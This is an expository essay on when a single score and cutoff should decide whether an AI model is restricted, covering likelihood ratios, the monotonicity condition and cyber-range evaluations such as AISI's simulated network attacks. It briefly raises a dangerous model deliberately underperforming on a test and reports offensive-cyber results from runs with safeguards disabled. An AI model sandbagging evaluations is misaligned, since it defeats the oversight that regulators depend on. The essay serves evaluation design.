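# When one score and one cutoff can decide whether an AI model is restricted

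## What does a rule with one score and one cutoff have to get right?

Under many AI safety policies, a developer or regulator restricts a model if its score exceeds a fixed cutoff. The score may be a benchmark result, a count of completed attacks or the amount of computation used in training. A cutoff can also trigger further testing. Under one developer's policy, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model that exceeds 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, must undergo a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Rules like this are easy to state and fairly easy to audit, but whether they make good use of the score depends on how danger varies with it.

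Suppose a rule restricts a model if it completes a simulated network attack in more than five of ten attempts. The *score* is the number of completed attempts, and the *cutoff* is five. The restriction might be stronger safeguards, access for vetted customers only, or no release at all. A *cutoff rule* restricts every model that scores above one cutoff and no other model. A model is *dangerous* if it would cause unacceptable harm once its developer released it under the conditions being considered, and *safe* if it would not. Nobody can observe which it is when the decision is due, so the rule relies on the score.

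The test in this example is a real one, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Named "The Last Ones", it is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

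A harder test narrows that gap but doesn't close it. In December 2026 AISI announced results on a hardened network, Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the model ran with its safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders. A model with a perfect score under those conditions might still be safe to release with its safeguards on, or to a small group of vetted users.

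In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule. It would require enhanced safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. They test this with a confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates compatible with the result, and require its lower end to be above zero. With the type of interval they use, one successful attempt is enough, so the cutoff is in effect zero completions. They intend the rule as a minimum tripwire and say it should not decide a release by itself.

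### Two errors, and the weight of a score

A cutoff rule can release a dangerous model or restrict a safe one. Counting these errors requires many models, so suppose there are 100, 5 dangerous and 95 safe. To keep the table short, each model completes 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 of its ten attempts. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Score | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
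|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 9.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 17% | 3.8 |

With the cutoff at five, the rule restricts 12 models, 3 of them dangerous and 9 safe. Its *hit rate*, the share of dangerous models that it restricts, is 3 in 5, or 60 percent. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of safe models that it restricts, is 9 in 95, or about 9.5 percent. Lowering the cutoff to three adds the 11 models that score four, which raises the hit rate to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 20 percent. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible cutoff. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous is different from both rates. With the cutoff at five, it is only 3 in 12, or 25 percent, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

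The *prior probability* is the share of models that are dangerous before anyone looks at a score, here 5 percent. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a particular score is from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Two of the 5 dangerous models score six, which is 40 percent, and so do 4 of the 95 safe ones, which is 4.2 percent, so the ratio for a score of six is 9.5. A ratio above one raises the probability that a model is dangerous, and a ratio below one lowers it. A score of two has a ratio of exactly one, so 5 percent of the models with that score are dangerous, the same share as in the whole set.

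By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is dangerous after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For a model that scores six, multiplying by 9.5 gives odds of 1 to 2. That is a probability of one third, which matches the count of 2 in 6.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. Kaur warns that a procedure's success rate against unsafe models means little without its success rate against safe ones. If a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of both, the likelihood ratio is one whether it succeeds or fails, and the evaluator learns nothing about whether the model is safe.

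### Higher on average, higher at every step

Dangerous models in the table complete 5.2 tasks on average, compared with 1.5 for safe ones. The table also meets a stricter standard, since a cutoff between any two neighbouring scores restricts a larger share of the dangerous models than of the safe ones. The score is therefore informative, but a higher score here is not always stronger evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio rises to 9.5 at a score of six, then falls to 3.8 at eight. A model that scores eight is half as likely to be dangerous as one that scores six, but any cutoff that restricts models that score six also restricts those that score eight.

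The table violates the *monotonicity condition*, which requires that the likelihood ratio never fall as the score rises. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, a paper on measures of risk scores in general, states the condition in another form, that the probability of the outcome given the score never falls as the score rises. The two forms are equivalent because, by Bayes' rule, for a given prior the odds of danger at each score are the likelihood ratio times a constant. Baranovski also stresses that the condition concerns both groups together. Nobody could find the failure in the table by studying dangerous models alone.

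The subject here is the monotonicity condition, which is separate from whether the cutoff is in the right place. The right place depends on the prior and on how bad each error is. Together these fix the critical ratio, written *k*, which is the likelihood ratio above which restricting does less harm on average than releasing. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is far worse than a needless delay will want a lower cutoff than someone who weighs the two more evenly, even if they agree entirely about the table. They can move a cutoff that is in the wrong place, but no cutoff will treat the sixes more strictly than the eights.

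### Which models do the probabilities range over?

Each frontier model is unique, and its release either would cause unacceptable harm or would not. Inspecting that model alone can't reveal a 5 percent probability of harm. Assigning a probability requires a *reference population*, a set of real or imagined models that the model under test might as well have come from. This assumes that, before the model is scored, nothing known about it distinguishes it from the others in a way that bears on danger.

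The conditions of release also have to be the same across the population. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, argue that a model's risk changes with its users and setting, and so is not intrinsic to the model. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same model can be unacceptable with open weights, which anyone may download and alter, but potentially acceptable behind strong access controls. It would then count as dangerous in one reference population and safe in another.

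The test conditions matter as much. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent on The Last Ones when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that completes nothing on the smaller budget may complete the attack on the larger one. Chance also affects the score. Anterola and colleagues report 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3. A result of 2 in 10 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. An estimate of the probability of a score therefore has to account for variation between repeated tests of the same model as well as differences between models.

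The rule also has to define what counts as one model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With the cutoff at five, the rule would restrict the newer version but not the earlier one, even though both have the same name.

Whether the monotonicity condition holds can depend on whether versions of a model are counted separately or together. Suppose the five safe models with a score of eight in the constructed table are checkpoints of a single model, and an analyst counts them once. That leaves 91 safe models. The likelihood ratio becomes 9.1 at a score of six and 18.2 at eight, so it now rises with the score throughout the table, and the condition holds even though no model's behaviour has changed.

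Disagreement about the prior matters less. Suppose 20 models in 100 were dangerous instead of 5, with the scores within each group spread as before. The share of dangerous models would rise from 33 to about 70 percent among the sixes, and from 17 to about 49 percent among the eights. The likelihood ratios would not change, so the dip would remain. Two people with very different estimates of how common dangerous models are can therefore agree on whether the condition holds, provided they agree on which models belong in each group and how common each model is within its group.

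Real data offer little help with that choice. Anterola and colleagues list six models with results on The Last Ones. Four never completed it, GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times in the newer result. These counts don't show which models are dangerous. Kaur suggests running a test on a reference model known to have the capability, which would show how often the test detects it. But a capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and Kaur concedes that the corresponding rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate.

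The population of models also changes. Engadget recounts that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two did, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A reference population of models like GPT-5.6 Sol would have included none that solved it, and so would have provided no evidence about what such a score means.

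### A monotone rule and monotone risk

A policy can guarantee that a higher score never brings a weaker restriction. Banerjee and Raju prove this for CENTRY, their proposed system for estimating the risk of a deployed AI system and adjusting restrictions while it runs. CENTRY assigns a risk rating between 0 and 1. Cutoffs divide that scale into tiers, and each tier carries a restriction at least as strong as the one below it. The higher of any two ratings falls in the same tier or a higher one, so it cannot bring a weaker restriction. This would hold even if the ratings were random. Banerjee and Raju call the ordering of tiers "a design property", which anyone writing a rule-based policy can include.

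Whether risk rises with the score is an empirical matter that the wording of a rule can't change. Suppose a policy requires extra monitoring for models in the constructed table that score four or six, and forbids the release of those that score eight. The rule is monotone, since its restrictions never loosen as the score rises. But it puts its harshest restriction on the models that score eight, of which one in six is dangerous, and a milder one on those that score six, of which one in three is dangerous.

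Banerjee and Raju need a different theorem, with stronger premises, to get from ratings to actual risk. Suppose there is at most a probability η that true risk exceeds its limit while the rating is at or below the cutoff, and at most a probability α that the rating exceeds the cutoff. Then the probability that true risk exceeds its limit is at most η + α, because whenever it does, the rating is either above the cutoff or at or below it. The difficult premise is the bound η on danger that the rating misses, which they accept has to come from evidence. In the constructed table, with the cutoff at five, the figure corresponding to η is 2 in 100, because two dangerous models score below the cutoff, at two and four.

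This theorem does not require the monotonicity condition. A cutoff rule can keep missed danger within a tolerable limit even if the likelihood ratio rises and falls as the score increases, and that may be enough for some regulators. But a different rule using the same scores might catch more dangerous models without restricting more safe ones.

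## When is one cutoff the best possible rule?

The best rule for a given score restricts the models at each value if restricting them does less harm on average than releasing them, and releases them otherwise. This rule minimizes total harm because the choice at one value doesn't limit the choice at another. Sometimes the rule is a single cutoff, but in other cases it restricts models in the middle of the range and releases those at the top.

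### The cheaper action at each score

Let *p* be the prior probability that a model is dangerous. Write C_miss for the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C_alarm for the cost of restricting a safe one, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Among the models with a particular score *s*, let *q* be the share that are dangerous. Releasing one of them costs *q* × C_miss on average, and restricting it costs (1 − *q*) × C_alarm. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

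*q* / (1 − *q*) > C_alarm / C_miss.

By Bayes' rule, the left side equals the prior odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(*s*). Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the least-cost rule, which is to restrict when

L(*s*) > *k*, where *k* = (1 − *p*) × C_alarm / (*p* × C_miss).

This *k* is the critical ratio. It rises if dangerous models are rarer or false alarms are more harmful, and falls if misses are more harmful. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a catastrophe.

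The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the same rule without assuming that correct decisions have zero loss. Restricting a dangerous model might still leave some harm, for instance if someone steals it, and releasing a safe one brings benefits. Here, C_miss is the extra loss from releasing a dangerous model rather than restricting it, and C_alarm is the extra loss from restricting a safe model rather than releasing it. The rule keeps its form as long as both are positive.

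In the constructed table of the previous section, the prior odds are 1 to 19. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is 19/4, or 4.75. Only a score of six has a likelihood ratio above this, at 9.5. The ratio is 3.8 at eight and at most 1.9 everywhere else, so the best possible rule restricts the sixes and releases everything else, including the eights. It makes 4 false alarms, which count one unit each, and 3 misses, which count four each, for a total loss of 16 units. The best cutoff rule restricts both the sixes and the eights, and its total loss is 17.

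The rule is equivalent to restricting a model when its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *R*), where a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm. At four to one the limit is 20 percent, which falls between the sixes, 33 percent of which are dangerous, and the eights, at 17 percent. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to donated kidneys, which an allocation system can keep in the usual sequence of offers or route outside it. If wrongly diverting a kidney is counted as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in sequence, the system keeps a kidney only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

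Kaplow (2014), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, applies the same framework to law. He observes that many rules on liability or prohibition amount to acting when the strength of the evidence passes a threshold, and adds that framing rules this way also helps with those that are not true likelihood ratio tests. A cutoff on an AI evaluation score is not a true likelihood ratio test if the likelihood ratio falls as the score rises in any range where that affects the decision.

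### Why the ratio must never fall

Suppose first that the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. If it exceeds *k* at some score, it also exceeds *k* at every higher score. So for any value of *k*, the least-cost rule restricts exactly the models that score above a single cutoff.

If the ratio falls somewhere, then some lower score *a* has a larger ratio than some higher score *b*. For any *k* between those two ratios, the least-cost rule restricts models that score *a* and releases models that score *b*, which no cutoff rule can do. Such a *k* can always arise, because for any prior, some pair of costs produces it. A cutoff rule therefore has the lowest cost for every *k* exactly when the monotonicity condition holds.

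Tasche (2002), in *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities*, reaches the same result for banks, with the condition stated in terms of probability. Draft rules under the Basel II accord on bank capital required a bank's ratings to rank borrowers by their probability of default. Tasche showed that this requirement has a basis in decision theory, because cutoff rules make the best use of the information in a score only if the score has this property. He adds that the result takes the score as given. A different score might better separate borrowers who default from those who don't, and a score that meets the condition can still be a poor one.

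A cutoff can still be the best possible rule when several scores have the same ratio. If that ratio equals *k*, restricting and releasing have the same expected loss at those scores, so a cutoff is one of several equally good rules. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a paper on judging surgical video when experts disagree, makes the same point about its own threshold.

The units of the score don't matter either. If a regulator converts a percentage into a logarithm, or into anything else that keeps the models in the same order, and converts the cutoff the same way, the same models stay above it. A conversion that changes the order can in principle repair a bad score. Tasche (2006) notes in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* that the likelihood ratio always satisfies the condition when used as the score. In the constructed table, models that scored 6 would get a new score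 of 9.5, and those that scored 8 would get 3.8. But a regulator would have to know the ratio at each score to do this, and could then write the least-cost rule directly.

### How the stakes move the cutoff

A constructed example, Example A, shows a score that meets the condition everywhere. Suppose the scores of safe models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of dangerous models follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Dividing the second density by the first gives

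L(*s*) = exp(−(*s* − 2)²/2 + *s*²/2) = exp(2*s* − 2).

The squared terms cancel because the two spreads are equal, and the remaining ratio always rises with the score. The ratio is 0.14 at a score of 0, exactly 1 at a score of 1, and 7.4 at a score of 2. Setting the ratio equal to *k* and solving for the score gives the best cutoff, 1 + ln(*k*)/2.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | *k* | Best cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
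|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.32 | 75% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 97% | 43% |

Both rows assume that 5 percent of models are dangerous. Among 1,000 models, the first rule misses about 12 of the 50 dangerous ones and restricts 89 safe ones. The second misses about 2 dangerous models and restricts 411 safe ones. People who disagree about the stakes will disagree about which rule is better, but both sides want a cutoff rule and can calculate their preferred cutoffs from the same formula. A tenfold change in either the cost ratio or the prior odds moves the cutoff by the same 1.15 points, because *k* depends only on the product of the two.

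The best cutoff can be extremely strict when the stakes and the prior probability that a model is unsafe are both high. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. That makes *k* equal to 0.01. In Example A, the cutoff would fall to −1.30, and the rule would restrict 90 percent of safe models. Kaur also calculates how much testing would justify a release under those assumptions. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model does so half as often, the evaluator must run at least 915 prompts without getting any harmful output. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097.

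Counts of successes can also meet the condition. Suppose every dangerous model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts at a simulated attack and every safe model in 10 percent (again constructed figures), with independent attempts. A success is four times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and a failure is two thirds as probable. Replacing one failure with one success therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by six, whatever the count. In ten attempts, the ratio is 0.62 for two successes and 3.7 for three. With *k* at 1.9, the best rule restricts models with three or more successes, which catches 83 percent of dangerous models and restricts 7 percent of safe ones. With *k* at 0.19, it restricts models with two or more.

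*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves a more general version for votes. The likelihood ratio still rises with the number of votes in favour when the voters' errors are correlated, provided the correlation is equally strong whether the right answer is yes or no. The paper also proves that the best vote threshold never falls as wrongful acceptances become more harmful.

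### Fixing the false-alarm rate

The critical ratio contains a prior, and nobody has a defensible estimate of how many frontier models would cause unacceptable harm if released. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing, leads to the same kind of rule without a prior or any values for how bad each type of error is. A regulator sets the largest false-alarm rate it will tolerate and looks for the rule with the highest hit rate within that limit. The best rule is to restrict models whose likelihood ratio exceeds some level *t*, chosen so that the false-alarm rate just reaches the limit. Neyman and Pearson published the result in 1933 in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

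*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a short proof that reuses the cost argument. Suppose a rule restricts a model when the ratio exceeds *t*. For any prior, we can choose costs that make the critical ratio equal to *t*, and by the earlier derivation, no other rule then has a lower average cost. But a rule with a higher hit rate and an equal or lower false-alarm rate would have a lower average cost, because it would miss fewer dangerous models without restricting more safe ones. So no such rule exists. This conclusion holds even for someone who rejects the chosen prior and costs, because it refers only to hit rates and false-alarm rates.

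In the constructed table, suppose the regulator will tolerate false alarms for at most 6 percent of safe models. Among cutoff rules that restrict at least one model, only the rule restricting models that score 8 stays within the limit. It catches 1 of the 5 dangerous models and restricts 5 of the 95 safe ones. Restricting only models that score 6 catches 2 dangerous models and restricts 4 safe ones. This second rule is better on both counts, regardless of how common dangerous models are or how bad it would be to miss one.

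When there are only a few possible scores, a cutoff may not use up the regulator's allowance exactly. The full version of the lemma handles this with a rule that restricts a random fraction of the models at one score. Tasche (2002) remarks that practitioners seldom use such randomised tests because deciding by coin toss seems very strange. A regulator can instead leave part of the allowance unused. Restricting all models above some likelihood ratio is still the best rule at the false-alarm rate it actually has.

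If the condition holds, the likelihood ratio is above *t* exactly when the score is above some cutoff, so cutoff rules are best at every tolerated false-alarm rate. Tasche also proves the converse, for continuous scores whose ratio has no flat stretches, and relates it to the shape of the ROC curve. Suppose that at every false-alarm rate some cutoff rule is best. By the lemma, for any level *r*, the rule that restricts when the ratio exceeds *r* is the only best rule at its own false-alarm rate, apart from differences at scores that together have zero probability. The best cutoff rule at that rate must therefore be the same rule. So the scores with a ratio above any given level all lie on one side of a single cutoff, and the ratio can never rise and then fall.

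A safety regulator may prefer to limit misses. In Tasche's later paper, the bank does this by capping the share of future defaulters it wrongly clears, and it minimizes false alarms within that cap. The lemma also covers this version, with the two groups swapped. In Example A, capping misses at 5 percent puts the cutoff at 0.36 and produces false alarms for 36 percent of safe models. Capping false alarms at 5 percent puts the cutoff at 1.64 and misses 36 percent of dangerous models.

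The lemma still leaves the regulator with a value judgement. A regulator who accepts a 9 percent false-alarm rate in Example A has in effect chosen a critical ratio of 1.9. If it believes that 5 percent of models are dangerous, it is treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and if it believes the share is 1 percent, 52 times as bad. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly separates controlling errors from choosing the best threshold. Standard inequalities can guarantee error control at any chosen threshold, but finding the best one requires a calculation that uses prior weights and how bad each error is. The lemma also requires the distribution of scores in each group, so the objection that nobody knows how dangerous models score applies to both routes.

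### When one crossing is enough

A regulator that knows its critical ratio, *k*, does not need the full condition. A single cutoff is the best possible rule if the likelihood ratio stays at or below *k* up to some score and at or above *k* from then on. The ratio can rise and fall within each of these ranges, because the decision at a score depends only on which side of *k* the ratio lies.

In the constructed table, the form of the best rule changes only if the critical ratio *k* lies inside the dip, between 3.8 and 9.5. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, *k* is in that range when a miss is between two and five times as bad as a false alarm. If a regulator considers a miss ten times as bad, *k* is 1.9, and no rule does better than the cutoff at five, even though the table violates the monotonicity condition.

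But suppose the same regulator learns that only 2 percent of models are dangerous. The scores within each group are spread as before, and the regulator still thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The critical ratio rises to 4.9, which falls inside the dip. The best rule now releases models that score eight, and no cutoff can reproduce that rule.

The full condition means that the ratio crosses every possible value of *k* just once. This matters for a policy that has to last while estimates of danger change, or serve people who disagree about the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses when an AI system should hand a task over instead of acting on it, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that higher stakes require accepting more false alarms from the same detector in exchange for fewer misses. Moving one cutoff is the best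 way to make that exchange only if the ratio crosses each new value of *k* once. If it does so for all plausible values of *k*, a dip in the ratio outside that range is harmless.

An analyst who considers only cutoffs can easily miss that another kind of rule would cost less. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), which deals with cutoffs for a blood biomarker, writes the average cost of a cutoff as the cost of its misses plus that of its false alarms, and then differentiates to find the minimum. Raising the cutoff slightly releases the models just above it, which saves money on average if their likelihood ratio is below *k* and loses money if it is above. The cost therefore stops changing where the ratio equals *k*, reaching a low point if the ratio is rising through *k* and a peak if it is falling. A ratio that crosses *k* several times can produce several low points.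 The analyst can compare them and choose the lowest, but this finds only the best cutoff, because the search doesn't include other kinds of rule.

### Why higher scores on average are not enough

A higher average score among dangerous models, which people often cite to defend a score, does not guarantee that a cutoff will do better than choosing models at random. Suppose every safe model scores 4, while half the dangerous models score 0 and half score 10. The dangerous models have the higher mean, 5 against 4, but restricting every model that scores above 2 would restrict all of the safe models and only half of the dangerous ones.

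The table in the previous section met a stricter standard, since every cutoff restricted at least as large a share of dangerous models as of safe ones. Statisticians then call the dangerous scores *stochastically larger*. This standard rules out the case just described. Baranovski proves that the monotonicity condition implies it. If a higher score never makes danger less likely, the share of dangerous models scoring at or below any cutoff is no larger than the share of safe models doing so. The converse is false, since the table met the standard but violated the monotonicity condition. The following constructed counterexample, with 40 models and three scores, is more damaging.

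| Score | Dangerous models | Safe models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 21 | 0.14 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 6.0 |
| High | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

A cutoff below the middle score restricts 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. A cutoff above it restricts 30 percent and 20 percent. Dangerous models' scores are therefore stochastically larger than safe models' scores, and their mean is higher. With 10 dangerous models and 30 safe ones, and both kinds of error counting equally, *k* is 3, so the best possible rule restricts only the models with the middle score. It makes 7 errors (4 misses and 3 false alarms). The best cutoff that restricts anyone makes 10 errors (1 miss and 9 false alarms), and so does releasing all 40 models. A regulator limited to cutoffs would therefore gain nothing from this test, even though the score is informative.

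Stochastic ordering doesn't guarantee that a cutoff is the best rule, because it only compares everything above one cutoff with everything below it. In the counterexample, the many dangerous models with the middle score make the whole group above the lower cutoff look dangerous, so the models with the high score are restricted too. Baranovski measures a cutoff by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is zero for a rule that restricts models at random. Stochastic ordering guarantees only that this difference is never negative, so a cutoff does at least as well as restricting models at random. The monotonicity condition is needed to guarantee that no other rule using the same score does better.

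## Does one cutoff still work when danger comes in degrees?

The rules above treat every model as either dangerous or safe. But one model may succeed at an attack in one attempt out of ten, and another in nine. Suppose instead that each model has a *capability*, a number on a continuous scale, such as its underlying success rate at an attack. A cutoff can still be the best rule, depending on whether the test meets a stronger version of the monotonicity condition and on how the harm and benefit of releasing a model change with its capability.

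### One cutoff for every level of capability

When capability is a scale instead of two classes, each score has a likelihood ratio for every pair of levels, not just one. Each ratio is the probability of the score at the higher level divided by its probability at the lower level. A test has a *monotone likelihood ratio* if none of these ratios falls as the score rises.

*The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) works out what this condition implies for decisions, and *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1959), a standard textbook, proves the case of two possible actions. Suppose a regulator accepts models up to some limit of capability and wants to flag the rest. It sets the cutoff so that a model exactly at the limit has, say, a 5 percent chance of being flagged. No other rule that flags a model at the limit 5 percent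 of the time or less is more likely to catch a model above it, however far above. Statisticians call the regulator's cutoff test *uniformly most powerful*.

The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to one pair of levels at a time. For the limit and any one higher level, the lemma's best rule is a cutoff, because the likelihood ratio rises with the score. The 5 percent requirement determines the cutoff and refers only to models at the limit, so the cutoff is the same for every higher level. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that, among rules with a 5 percent chance of flagging a model at the limit, the cutoff rule is the least likely to flag a model at any lower level.

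Lehmann's next theorem covers cases where some errors are worse than others. It assumes that releasing a model causes a smaller loss than restricting it when the model's capability is below some threshold, and a larger loss when it is above. Then for any rule, there is a cutoff rule whose expected loss is no higher at any capability. This is the cutoff rule that flags a model at the threshold as often as the original rule does. By the previous result, it flags more models above the threshold, where restricting causes the smaller loss, and fewer below it, where releasing does.

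This theorem needs no prior over capabilities, and the size of the losses doesn't matter as long as their difference changes sign once. Harm may grow slowly and then rise sharply, or it may level off. Two regulators who disagree widely about how bad the worst models are can both limit themselves to cutoff rules, although they may choose different cutoffs. Lehmann treats fixing a false-alarm rate as one simple way to choose the cutoff.

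### Counting successes in ten attempts

In a constructed example, a regulator gives each model ten independent attempts at a simulated attack and will accept a model whose true success rate is at most 10 percent. Each extra success multiplies the likelihood ratio of a 20 percent rate to a 10 percent rate by 2.25, and that of a 60 percent rate to a 10 percent rate by 13.5. Because both ratios rise with the number of successes, the same cutoff rule is the most powerful against either rate.

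| True success rate | Flagged at 3 or more successes | Flagged at 4 or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 40% | 83% | 62% |
| 60% | 99% | 95% |

If the regulator wants at most a 5 percent chance of flagging a model at the limit, it must flag at four or more successes in ten attempts. This is the most powerful ten-attempt rule at its false-alarm rate, but it still misses 88 percent of models whose success rate is 20 percent, twice the limit. Catching more of them without raising the false-alarm rate requires more attempts. With 100 attempts and a flag at 18 or more successes, the false-alarm rate at the limit is about 1 percent, and the rule catches 73 percent of models with a 20 percent success rate.

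Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, use a replacement argument to show why a rule that flags a lower count but not a higher one can't be best. Suppose a rule flags models with three successes but not those with four. A model whose success rate is at the 10 percent limit gets three successes 5.7 percent of the time and four 1.1 percent of the time. The regulator can therefore start flagging every model with four successes and stop flagging a randomly chosen 19 percent of those with three, without changing the false-alarm rate at the limit. The new rule flags models with a 20 percent success rate 4.9 percentage points more often and those with a 60 percent rate 10.3 points more often. It flags models with a 5 percent rate slightly less often. Repeating such swaps eventually produces a cutoff rule.

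Because the chance of a flag rises with capability, false alarms fall mostly on models just below the limit. In the table, a model at the limit is more than ten times as likely to trigger one as a model at half the limit. If harm grows gradually with capability, these mistakes matter least, because releasing a model near the limit is about as harmful as restricting it. In other fields, mistakes on borderline cases can be the most serious. *When accuracy hides risk* examines software that tells surgeons whether they have exposed the anatomy well enough to proceed. It proves that, among rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the most sensitive one wrongly confirms the most disputed cases. With the average set at 10 percent, the software wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21 percent) in which one of three experts had disagreed with the verdict that the view was insufficient.

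### From score to capability, and from capability to harm

A score can justify restricting a model only if a higher score indicates more capability and more capability brings more danger.

Evaluators can often design a test so that the relation between score and capability is monotone. If capability means the success rate at one task, counting successes over independent attempts is enough. If capability means the number of tasks in a fixed pool that the model can solve, testing it on a random sample from that pool also works. Lehmann proves the equivalent result for a factory inspector who samples items from a lot and counts the defective ones.

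If the score is capability plus random error, the condition holds whenever the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward. *Total Positivity Properties of American Options* (Glasserman, Li and Pirjol, 2026) lists the normal, logistic and Laplace distributions as examples. Lehmann's example of a failure is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. Suppose two models have capabilities of 0 and 1 and their scores have Cauchy errors. The likelihood ratio between them climbs to 2.6 at a score of about 1.6, then drops to 1.2 at a score of 10. An extreme score is probably the result of a large error, so it is weak evidence of which model produced it. The more capable model is still more likely to exceed any given cutoff.

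The relation between capability and danger is empirical, so no test design can guarantee it. Defining capability narrowly doesn't remove this problem. If capability means success at a simulated attack with no defenders, it is easy to measure, but the regulator still has to know how much harm that ability causes outside the simulation.

If both relations are monotone, the danger given the score is monotone too. Suppose that, once a model's capability is known, whether it is dangerous has no further effect on its score. (A dangerous model that deliberately underperformed would violate this.) The probability of a score from a dangerous model is then a sum over levels of capability:

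P(score | dangerous) = Σ P(level | dangerous) × P(score | level).

The same formula holds for safe models. Both factors are *totally positive of order 2*. A positive function K(*x*, *y*) has this property if the ratio K(*x*₂, *y*) / K(*x*₁, *y*) never falls as *y* rises, for any *x*₂ above *x*₁. Glasserman and colleagues use the basic composition formula, a standard result that combining two such functions in a sum or integral of this kind gives a third with the same property.

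To see why, take a high score and a low score and consider the difference

P(high | dangerous) × P(low | safe) − P(low | dangerous) × P(high | safe).

If we multiply out the sums and group the terms by pairs of capability levels, the difference becomes a sum of products. Each product has one factor that depends only on how scores vary with capability and another that depends only on how danger varies with capability. If both relations are monotone, neither factor is negative, so the difference isn't negative either. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least as large at the high score as at the low one, which is the monotonicity condition.

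In the following hypothetical example, equal numbers of models have success rates of 10, 20 and 60 percent, and each model gets ten attempts. In the "rising" column, 1, 5 and 50 percent of the models at these success rates are dangerous. In the "peaking" column, 1, 30 and 10 percent are dangerous.

| Successes | Share dangerous, rising | Share dangerous, peaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
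| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 29% | 18% |
| 6 | 49% | 10% |

Both columns use the same test, which has a monotone likelihood ratio. Even so, the share of dangerous models in the peaking column falls after three successes, because danger falls between the middle and the highest capability.

A better test would only make this failure more visible. With 100 attempts, nearly all the models with about 20 successes would be from the middle group, and nearly all those with about 60 would be from the most capable group. Between those scores, the share of dangerous models would fall from 30 to 10 percent, compared with 22 to 10 percent with ten attempts. Measurement error mixes the groups together, so a crude test can hide a drop that an accurate one reveals. A benchmark's precision is therefore no evidence that a cutoff on it makes sense. Separate evidence about actual harm is needed to establish whether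 danger rises with capability.

### Harm minus benefit

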